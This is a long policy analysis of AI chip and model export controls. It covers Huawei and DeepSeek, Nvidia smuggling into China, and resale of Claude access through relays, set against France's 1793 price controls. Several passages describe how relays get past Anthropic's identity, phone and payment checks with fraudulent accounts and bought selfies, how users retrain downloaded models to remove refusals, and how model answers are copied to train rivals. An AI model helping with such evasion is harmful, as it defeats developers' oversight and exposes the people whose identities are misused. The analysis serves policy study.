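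DeepSeek already uses Huawei's chips to answer its customers. In December 2026 it announced that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 tokens, the median wait for an answer to begin was 277 milliseconds, and text then arrived at roughly 138 tokens a second. These speeds are good, partly because DeepSeek could reuse stored work on most of the incoming text. But two hours of data chosen by the company don't establish how much of its traffic runs on Huawei chips.

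Training is harder. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even after Huawei sent engineers, so it went back to Nvidia. Huawei says its processors did some of the training for the later V4, but Quartz (2026) reported that outsiders don't know how much. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027, because it can't buy enough computing power elsewhere.

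Huawei's output depends mostly on how much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it can get. This is memory that manufacturers stack in layers and place beside the processor, and Chinese companies have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's expected 2026 production by source of memory:

| Chip | Units | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower type that Chinese makers can supply |
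| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips therefore contain foreign memory, some of it smuggled. A company in Shanghai can buy one of these chips lawfully, but the supply depends partly on smuggled memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2028, hardly more than it makes now.

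### Huawei's data centre at Horinger

The Horinger campus, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite photographs. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat the units could remove, and from that worked out how much power the computers inside could use. They assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before that building opened.

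Cottier and Bye estimate Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100e, about 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the world's largest. The 90 per cent interval is 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects growth to 141,000 H100e by early 2028, once two more buildings are running. China could still have more than 7 per cent of America's total computing power if it spreads its chips over more sites, though Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

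The width of that interval reflects how little outsiders can see. A licensed buyer of H200s has to give BIS a list of certain remote users, while analysts studying Horinger have to look for moving fan blades to tell whether a building is switched on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) suggests that American controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive. Its database covered only 10 to 20 per cent of China's AI computing power, though the paper found no lasting fall in coverage.

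### Export controls or industrial policy?

In an interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Jensen Huang claimed that Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. He wants to sell more chips there, so he has a reason to blame the controls. But the view that the controls helped Huawei has independent support. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Beijing pressed Chinese companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results because foreign chips were generally better. The controls gave those companies their own reason to switch, since Washington might cut off their supply.

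Beijing wanted self-sufficiency in semiconductors long before the controls, however. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* traces this ambition to a 2006 plan, followed in 2015 by targets for replacing imports. The study also found that research spending by Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment grew very quickly before and after the controls began. China made some of its fastest progress in solar cells and electric cars, where America imposed no export controls. Chipmaking equipment is a different business from AI chips, but the comparison is a good reason not to credit the controls with everything Huawei has achieved since 2022.

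The 2026 figures also suggest that Beijing is limiting Nvidia's sales. Washington blocked the H20 for nearly three of the first six months of 2025, but for most of the first half of 2026 it allowed H20 sales and conditionally allowed sales of the much stronger H200. If American rules were the main obstacle, Nvidia's shipments should have risen, but they fell by 44 per cent. China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) lists among the causes Beijing's promotion of local chips and its requirement that companies get approval to import even the Nvidia chips that Washington permits.

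These two causes are linked, because American controls helped shape Chinese policy. CSIS found that the 2018 ban on selling American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, alarmed leaders in government and business. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began removing American suppliers from its supply chain, a project that occupied more than 800 people, although no significant control applied to the company at the time.

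Other American controls, on chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory, limit how many chips Huawei can make and how good they are, while the controls on Nvidia's chips bring it customers. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei had put off selling its AI chips worldwide because it couldn't make enough for China. Some Chinese companies therefore presumably still have to choose between waiting, renting abroad and smuggling.

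Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Nvidia's shipments in China fell by about 530,000 chips and Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. Even if every additional Huawei chip replaced an Nvidia chip that Washington had blocked, Huawei made up at most about half the loss by number. It may have made up much more of the lost computing power, because its chips are faster at arithmetic than Nvidia's H20. Beijing also caused some of Nvidia's fall, so it is unknown how much of that fall, or of Huawei's rise, was due to American controls.

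Companies can also compensate for scarce chips by making their models more efficient. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories do this, and gives DeepSeek as the main example. The example supports the argument only up to a point, because DeepSeek trained the V3 and R1 models that made it famous on Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to comply with earlier American limits. DeepSeek had adapted to a weaker American chip, which is easier than doing without American chips.

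### After a company publishes its weights

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to record requests, refuse dangerous ones, or ban users. It can release a safer version but can't make anyone install it, and existing copies of the original still work after the company deletes it from its website.

Running such a copy doesn't take a large data centre. According to the vLLM software guide *DeepSeek V4 Flash*, a compressed version of the model fits on a single Huawei server. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described in November running a smaller Chinese model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on a laptop.

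Users can also retrain their copy on their own examples, which may improve it at a particular job or stop it from refusing dangerous requests. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, compared official releases with versions that outsiders made from them. In every size class, the best modified versions matched or beat the originals on standard tests, with the largest gains among small models. A developer's safety tests at release therefore don't cover the many modified versions that people will run later.

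Many people who choose a downloadable model pay DeepSeek or another host to run it, and the host can record requests as Anthropic does. For Anthropic and the American government, this is much the same as if users ran the model themselves, since someone else holds the records. As with relays, even a small shift to these models could increase use by people Anthropic can't identify.

### Who switches, and why

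The best downloadable models in late 2026 trail the best closed ones by some months, and most of the leading ones are Chinese. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 beat Nvidia's own downloadable model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, at coding. An earlier Stanford report, cited by Jin and colleagues, found that the gap between downloadable and closed models had narrowed from 8 per cent to 1.7 per cent on some benchmarks, but that measurement predates all the models of 2026 and so is little guide to the present gap. A lag of some months would matter a great deal for finding unknown flaws in software but hardly at all for sorting invoices.

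Switching also saves money and takes little effort. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, its stronger version cost $3.48 per million output tokens, against $25 for Anthropic's model and $30 for OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2026). Quartz reported that V4 works with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so programmers can change the model without changing the tool. Plenty of customers would have switched for the price alone, so their switching is not an effect of access limits.

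Chinese relay customers face a closer choice. Relays usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that officially cost $1, so output listed at $25 costs 25 yuan, or about $3.57. DeepSeek charges almost the same, and its customers don't risk a banned account or a fake model. People who still use relays at that price presumably think Claude is better. If Anthropic's identity checks raised relay prices, some of them would probably switch to DeepSeek, and their use would no longer appear in Anthropic's records.

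Jin and colleagues studied what developers did when American policy tightened. They counted how often programmers made their own copies, or "forks", of public software projects related to language models on GitHub. In the weeks around major American policy events, projects associated with China gained 0.143 more forks per project per week and American projects gained 0.012 more, a difference of 131 forks a week across 1,000 projects. The difference was largest around the chip controls.

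This fits the idea that restrictions push developers towards models they can run themselves, but the researchers present it as an association. Chinese interest in language models might have grown quickly in those weeks anyway. The October 2022 controls, for example, came less than two months before the launch of ChatGPT. A fork is also only a copy of code, which its owner may never use. The strongest response followed limits on chips, so it is weak evidence about what people do when they lose access to a model.

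### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The order of 12 June 2026 that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 should be a much better test, because it was sudden and removed both models completely. The Commerce Department issued it as an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one named company without a general rule, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the letter.

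Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic disabled the models late that Friday. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. No comparable order could have recalled DeepSeek V4, because copies of its weights were already on other people's machines.

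There appears to be no public data on where the users went. The easiest substitute was an older Claude model, since the order covered only the two new ones, and Anthropic could still monitor users who switched to one. Others could have moved to OpenAI or Google, downloaded a Chinese model or waited. Anthropic could partly answer the question by checking its records for how many Fable 5 users went back to older Claude models and how many stopped sending requests.

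Even good data might show little switching to replacements. The models had been out for only a few days when they were disabled, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), so few companies can have built much around Fable 5. The shutdown lasted nineteen days, and anyone who expected the government to relent had little reason to buy servers and set up a downloaded model.

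The order may have had a slower effect on customers who never lost anything important. A German company that saw Washington turn off a model for every foreigner might keep a downloadable one ready in case it happens again, much as YMTC began replacing American suppliers before a significant control applied to it. Chatham House warned in April that American unpredictability gave allied countries reason to be careful about depending on AI they don't control. A count of users in June would miss this effect, but comparing the contracts that American and foreign customers signed in the following year would be more likely to reveal it.

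### Models for approved users only

Restricted releases such as Mythos 5 and the first version of GPT-5.6 leave a different group looking for substitutes. Most people never had access to these models, so researchers have no earlier use to follow. During the June order, the Commerce Department created a similar division between people with and without access by authorising release to specific trusted partners, according to Mayer Brown.

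There is very little public evidence about what the excluded users did instead. Most of those shut out of Mythos 5 could use Fable 5 once it returned, which would keep them in a channel that Anthropic monitors. But Fable's safeguards are likely to hinder a small security firm that tests its clients' systems by attacking them. Both the firm and a criminal could lawfully download a weaker model, remove its refusals and use that instead.

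Zhipu's staff and the developers of the covert platform for life scientists both turned to other models when Claude's safeguards got in their way, so determined users do switch models. But both groups were already evading Anthropic's rules, and neither case shows what an honest company does when it isn't on the approved list.

The companies running these lists could find out fairly easily. They know which applicants they turned away and could ask them, six months later, what they used instead. They could also check whether use of a restricted model's closest downloadable rivals drops soon after the model opens to everyone. A drop would suggest that some people had been using the rivals only because they couldn't get the restricted model.

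## Whether the French pattern predicts what happens to AI controls

Butter sales moved into the alleys of Paris because selling butter secretly paid well and hiding it was easy. Officials could also see much less in an alley than in a shop, and they couldn't watch every alley. AI controls should have similar results to the extent that the same conditions hold. Resold model access comes fairly close to meeting all of them. For chips, the profits are even more tempting than they were for butter, but the other conditions are met less fully.

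### Does evasion pay?

Sellers of smuggled AI chips in China have asked several times the factory price. *倒卖B300*, an article in the Chinese business magazine 财经杂志, puts the American factory price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips at about $550,000. In April 2026, dealers in Shenzhen asked 5.5 to 7 million yuan for one, or 1.5 to 1.9 times the factory price at the magazine's exchange rate of 6.7 yuan to the dollar. They asked more than 15 million yuan in September and more than 17 million on 10 October, when the price was at least 4.6 times the factory price. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that by late November sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price.

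These are asking prices, though, and the magazine's own reporting is a good reason to distrust them. It follows a speculator, Zhou Zijie, who flew to Shenzhen in August to look for B300s. He went to a hotel where he had heard an owner was staying and found forty or fifty people, all middlemen like himself. The closest he came to a deal was with an owner who would sell him one server only if he also ordered eight for later delivery. A supposed buyer sent him fake financial records. After two months he hadn't completed a single sale.

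Rents and the prices of older chips are more convincing evidence. Rents for B300s inside China rose by nearly 10 per cent from mid-November (方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, summarising South China Morning Post reporting). Servers with A100s, a five-year-old chip, had already tripled in price by June, to as much as $82,000, and some buyers were adapting gaming chips for AI work (James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). Few people would do that if they could easily get better chips.

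But a high price doesn't mean a large trade. Suppose smugglers sell 1,000 servers a month at $1 million each, and each costs them $600,000 to buy and deliver. Their profit is $400 million a month. After a crackdown, only 300 servers a month get through, each costs $1 million to buy and deliver, and the price rises to $2.5 million. The smugglers' monthly profit rises to $450 million, even though they sell 70 per cent fewer servers.

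The 2026 prices therefore show that evasion is profitable, but they also suggest that smugglers were falling further behind demand. A price from the previous winter gives less support to the case for controls. TechNews 科技新報's *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), which summarises the Financial Times, gives a black-market price of 4 million yuan for a B300 server about six months before June. That is less than 10% above the factory price in the Chinese magazine, so smugglers may have been meeting much of the demand for that model at the time.

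Relay services profit while charging less than the official price, and they would keep some of that profit if Anthropic lifted its ban. Under the General Maximum, a pedlar who sold butter below the legal limit would have had no reason to hide the price.

### Can sellers hide the goods cheaply?

Server racks may resemble grain, which was bulky and had to pass through a mill, while small purchases of model access may be more like butter and eggs, which were carried door to door in baskets.

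The butter comparison fits a programmer who buys a little Claude access well. Qian describes a separate trade in getting past each of Anthropic's checks. Some businesses supply foreign phone numbers and others payment cards. Agents recruit people in poorer countries to take the live selfies that some accounts require. She cites as a precedent the black market in iris scans for the Worldcoin project, where scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30.

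The comparison with France doesn't hold for bulk buyers. A merchant couldn't disguise a wagonload of wheat as a few pounds of butter, but an AI laboratory can make an enormous purchase look like thousands of small ones. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Butter also never had to pass through a government office to reach the buyer, whereas to get a real answer, a relay has to send the request to the real model, which the developer runs.

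Grain is a poor comparison for servers because a single smuggled server is worth millions of dollars. CNAS cites press reports of smugglers relabelling shipments as tea or toys. In larger schemes, smugglers mainly need to hide who the buyer is.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that investigators suspect of diverting chips, shows how little it might take to get around the controls. It became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, three weeks after Washington tightened controls on Chinese-headquartered buyers worldwide and four days after a newly formed Singapore company took it over. McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that Megaspeed had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought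 billions of dollars' worth of chips, which suppliers could sell it without a licence because it was Singaporean on paper.

Chip traders inside China have much less need to hide. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by a computer hardware publication, describes the trade there as "just a market". Its reporters met middlemen who matched buyers with suppliers, and repairers who salvaged parts from dead circuit boards. Smugglers take most of the legal risk before the chips reach China, whereas butter sellers in Paris risked denunciation at every sale.

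However, if hiding the trade were cheap, competition among smugglers should have kept prices close to the factory price. A fivefold markup means that servers are hard to obtain, that smugglers charge a lot for the risk, or both. A trader told Caijing magazine (财经杂志) that each extra middleman isolates another layer of risk, and every middleman wants a fee. Hiding the trade was probably much cheaper when a front company could order thousands of chips from a server maker than it is at the end of 2026.

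### Is the hidden channel harder to watch?

Displacement can reduce visibility only if someone was watching the open channel, and for chips it isn't obvious that anyone was. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that the Commerce Department approved H200 sales to a company whose Beijing office appeared vacant and whose owners had links to a blacklisted fund. The story comes from a minor outlet and needs better confirmation. If it is right, the government can approve a sale without learning much about who will use the chips.

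Smuggling still makes matters worse, because it bypasses the licence application, which at least gives investigators names to check. Black-market dealers may also sell to people an authorised distributor would refuse. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that one Shenzhen vendor said he also sold Nvidia chips to Russians and Iranians. This is only one dealer's claim, but a count of chips reaching China would miss such sales.

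The loss of visibility is clearest for model access. Anthropic can read a request that comes through a relay but usually can't tell who sent it. It can't see anything when someone works from saved answers instead. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, Qian found several collections of Claude's reasoning with no clear indication of where they came from.

Qian also worries about harm to people outside the trade. Someone who buys a stranger's face to open a Claude account can resell it for use in opening a fraudulent bank account, and the stranger may face the legal consequences. A displacement ratio leaves this harm out because it measures only access to the model.

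Before November 2026, the American government had poor visibility into chips rented abroad, in large part because it had chosen not to ask operators to report what their customers used.

### Can enforcement keep up?

The best evidence against the French pattern comes from November 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that early that month, before the new rule on rentals, Nvidia was already imposing a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota on partners that rented out its chips abroad. The rule took effect on 19 November, and within a week sellers were offering thousands of B300s that had been meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. Jack Duhamel, who runs a marketplace for AI hardware, said one seller gave the rule as its reason.

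Other Asian data centres looked for new tenants and were "trying to broker it into the US", according to a chief executive quoted in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026). Nvidia also reportedly stopped shipping servers to four South-East Asian countries.

The American government didn't need to search any buildings to bring this about, because data-centre owners want to buy more chips and the best ones come from very few companies. The Convention had no comparable hold over farmers, who could plant next year's wheat without its permission.

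But by the time enforcement arrived, Chinese companies had been renting chips abroad for years. McGuire reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but that Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. One of those customers may have been Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker. The controls don't stop companies from selling chips to Chinese firms inside the United States. McGuire sees a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies.

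As prosecutors pursue some older schemes, the known scale of the problem grows. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) reports the 1 October arrest of a technology company's owner, whom the department accuses of smuggling servers to China.

The rule's effect also depends on who buys the B300s that went on sale in November. It will have taken computing power away from Chinese users if American cloud companies buy them, but if front companies buy them and ship them to Shenzhen, chips that Chinese users had been renting will have been smuggled into China instead.

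Some demand is going to Chinese chips instead. 方 cites a Reuters report that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to them.

Keeping up is harder for a model company, because relays can replace banned accounts within hours. Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which fraudsters exploited most, so honest students and founders now face more checks too. Once someone has copied an ability into a downloadable model, Anthropic can't cut off access to it by banning accounts.

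### Where the cases differ

The Maximum capped prices for everyone, while export controls bar certain buyers and leave prices free. A farmer who obeyed the Maximum could lose money on every sack of grain, but Nvidia can sell a server in Texas for the same $550,000 it might have charged in Shanghai. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said she expected strong results despite the new rule because demand far exceeded supply. The extra $2 million or more that a server fetches in Shenzhen goes to middlemen. Nvidia therefore has less reason to break the law than its buyers do, although some of its employees may be tempted. This would change if chips became plentiful and Nvidia had trouble finding other customers.

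The aims also differ. The Maximum was meant to bring goods to people, so a grocer who hid soap in his cellar defeated it, and empty shelves were a sign of failure. A chipmaker that withholds a server from a Chinese buyer is complying with export controls, and a shortage of Nvidia chips in China is a sign that the controls are denying access. The French experience is more relevant to whether a control keeps use visible, because secret sales defeat that purpose now as they did in 1793.

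Advanced chips are easier to count than French harvests were, because they come from a handful of designers and manufacturers that know how many they have made, while French food came from countless farms whose output officials could only estimate. McGuire notes that the November rule also restored limits meant to stop Chinese shell companies from ordering AI chips from TSMC and Samsung, two of the few manufacturers that can make them. But chips change hands many times after they leave the factory, and most of the known smuggling happened at that stage.

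The French government also ruled the people it was trying to control, so it could jail sellers, fine buyers and reward informers. The US government can arrest a chip broker who travels to the United States, but it can't send inspectors into Shenzhen, where the sale is legal. China's limits on imported chips may sometimes help the US government, but China imposes them for its own reasons and can remove them.

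Unlike grain, model access can also be copied. A family could eat a smuggled sack of wheat only once, but a laboratory that collects enough answers from Claude can train a model on them and serve millions of people who never contact Anthropic. A displacement ratio of 0.05, measured in tokens, could therefore understate the leak, because those tokens could help to build a substitute for much of the rest. The copy will probably be worse than the original, and the seriousness of the leak depends on how much worse.

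### Has the shortage moved somewhere else?

方 reports that in late November 2026 the rent for B300 chips rose in China, while the hourly rent in the United States fell to $7.19, about 7 per cent below October's $7.72. The number of chips in the world had not changed, but Asian data centres were offering their spare capacity to Americans. This looks much like France under the General Maximum, when Paris had food while Mantes went hungry.

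The new rule can't explain the whole change. American rents had been softening because chips were relatively plentiful there, and the October price predates the rule. Two or three weeks of prices are also very little evidence.

Even if the rule caused all of it, the resemblance to Mantes would be limited. The government was supposed to feed people in Mantes, whereas the rule is meant to leave Chinese companies with fewer chips. A closer counterpart would be a shortage at an institution the rule was not aimed at, such as a university in Kuala Lumpur. So far, reports from Asia describe spare capacity and falling rents, which should help such a university, at least at first.

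There may already be a shortage of this kind inside China. Buyers who can't get a B300 have turned to the H200, H100 and A100, according to 方, and James found that some were buying gaming chips. A small laboratory that only wanted an A100 may now pay three times as much, and gamers face new competition for gaming chips. No one has seized any chips, but bidding has pushed scarcity from large buyers to small ones.

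Controls on models have no good counterpart to taking goods from one group and giving them to another. When Anthropic shuts out a customer in Beijing, it may free some computing power for other customers, but it doesn't transfer the model to them. The June 2026 order temporarily cut off everyone's access to Fable 5.

### The policy positions and the facts they depend on

Qian argues that every layer of access control has led to a layer of evasion. In her view, blocks "rarely" stop determined users but make access harder, which creates a profitable market for ways around them, as China's internet censorship did. CNAS thinks smuggling has grown large partly because BIS had too few resources to stop it, and that better enforcement could shrink it.

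CNAS wants more money for BIS, and it also wants exporters to notify the agency whenever controlled chips are exported, re-exported or transferred to a new owner. Such notices could have alerted BIS when Nvidia's other customers kept supplying Megaspeed. CNAS would also give intelligence agencies a larger role and let private citizens sue violators for a share of the penalty. It calculates that several smuggling cases from 2024 could each have led to penalties of over $200 million, more than BIS's annual budget at the time.

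Qian and CNAS disagree mainly about how hard it is to replace what enforcement removes, and Qian is probably right about accounts and CNAS about chips. A relay that loses an account may be able to replace it with a new phone number and a stranger's selfie, while a smuggler who loses a server needs at least $550,000 and a supplier willing to take the risk again. Access to Claude was still selling at a tenth of the official price after the first identity checks, but the black-market price of B300s rose several-fold during the crackdown on smuggling.

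Chatham House agrees with Qian that people will get around any single control, but concludes that governments should use several at once. It suggests limiting the computing power available for training, limiting the queries people can run, and checking the identity of cloud customers. Which view is right depends on whether one evasion service can defeat several controls together. A relay can defeat Anthropic's region, phone, payment and identity checks, because its suppliers get past all four and its customers just pay. But it does not give a laboratory the chips to train a large model, so combining controls on chips and accounts is stronger than putting four checks on the same account.

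Anthropic thinks that evasion strengthens the case for chip controls. It says that much of Chinese laboratories' fast progress, which can look like proof that the controls have failed, comes from copying American models, and that copying on this scale takes advanced chips. Chatham House instead attributes DeepSeek's results to better memory management and synthetic data (data generated by a model). These explanations overlap if some of the synthetic data came from Claude. Settling the matter would require measuring how much worse the Chinese models would be without answers from American models in their training data, and no outsider has the records to do that.

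A rough calculation suggests that learning from the copied answers takes few chips. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each token and each of the model's active parameters, meaning the weights it uses to process that token. Suppose the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February averaged 2,000 tokens, and a laboratory trained a model with 30 billion active parameters on all of them once:

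6 × 30 billion × 32 billion ≈ 5.8 × 10²¹ operations

An H100 that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 170 days, so a server with eight of them would need about three weeks. If the exchanges were ten times as long, ten such servers could finish in the same three weeks. Chip controls can hardly prevent that. Anthropic's argument is stronger for the rest of the work, because a laboratory needs far more chips to train the underlying model, improve it by trial and error, and run it for customers.

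The case for more lawful sales is that the American government knows who and where a licensed buyer is, and has some influence over them. The H200 policy of January 2026, for example, requires applicants to list certain remote users. *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) reports that in September Nvidia sent its first small shipments to China after months of almost no sales, under tightly controlled terms. President Trump has said that sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips might follow in two or three years, once something newer is available.

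McGuire expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of 2026, which would keep the restrictions on Blackwell sales to China in place for at least 18 months. In *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China*, an article for CNAS, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose renting the chips as a compromise. They argue that selling them outright reduces America's lead for little benefit. Renting would also let the operator cut the customer off.

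Supporters of lawful sales and supporters of stricter enforcement both need to know how many smuggled chips each lawful sale replaces. If 100 licensed chips replace 80 smuggled ones, China gains 20 chips on balance and the American government gains a record of 100. If they replace only 10, China gains 90. Lawful sales probably replace some smuggled chips, since black-market demand seemed to fall in July 2025 when Washington said H20 sales could resume. B300 prices kept rising after the September shipments, but such small shipments could hardly have satisfied the market.

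Anthropic's disagreement with the advocates of sales depends on what Chinese laboratories would do with the extra chips. Sales would do less to help them catch up if they used most of the chips to answer customers' questions than if they trained larger models. Selling model access has a different problem. According to Qian, many relay customers pay about 14 per cent of the official price, so even if Anthropic opened in China, they might not want to pay seven times as much to use a channel where they can be monitored.

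### Predictions and findings

The French pattern does better at predicting that some people will evade AI controls than at predicting how much access they will recover.

| What the French pattern predicts | What was found | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion pays well | Black-market servers cost several times the factory price; relays profit while selling below the official price | Strong for chips, though many prices are only asking prices; moderate for relays |
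| Some blocked demand moves into hidden channels | Smugglers supply chips and relays supply model access, but both sell to some people who would have used them anyway | Strong that it happens; weak on how much |
| Hidden supply replaces most of what the control blocks | High and rising chip prices suggest that many buyers go without; nobody has measured this for models | Moderate against for chips; very weak for models |
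| Small, easily hidden purchases are harder to stop than bulky ones | Relays replace accounts within hours, but smugglers have also moved servers in bulk by hiding the buyer | Moderate for small purchases of model access; the comparison fails for servers |
| Use becomes harder to see | Relays hide customers' identities but not most requests; smuggled chips are out of view, but licensed ones are also hard to monitor | Moderate for models; weak for chips |
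| Enforcement can't keep up | The November 2026 rule quickly disrupted rentals, after years of delay; relays recover quickly from bans | Moderate for relays; weak against for chips, because the rule is so new |
| Producers hold goods back or sell them secretly | Chipmakers can sell to other buyers at full price; the known smuggling runs mainly through intermediaries | Strong against for chipmakers |
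| Scarcity moves from favoured buyers to others | Rents rose in China and fell in the United States; older chips became dearer in China; there is no sign yet of shortages in South-East Asia | Weak |
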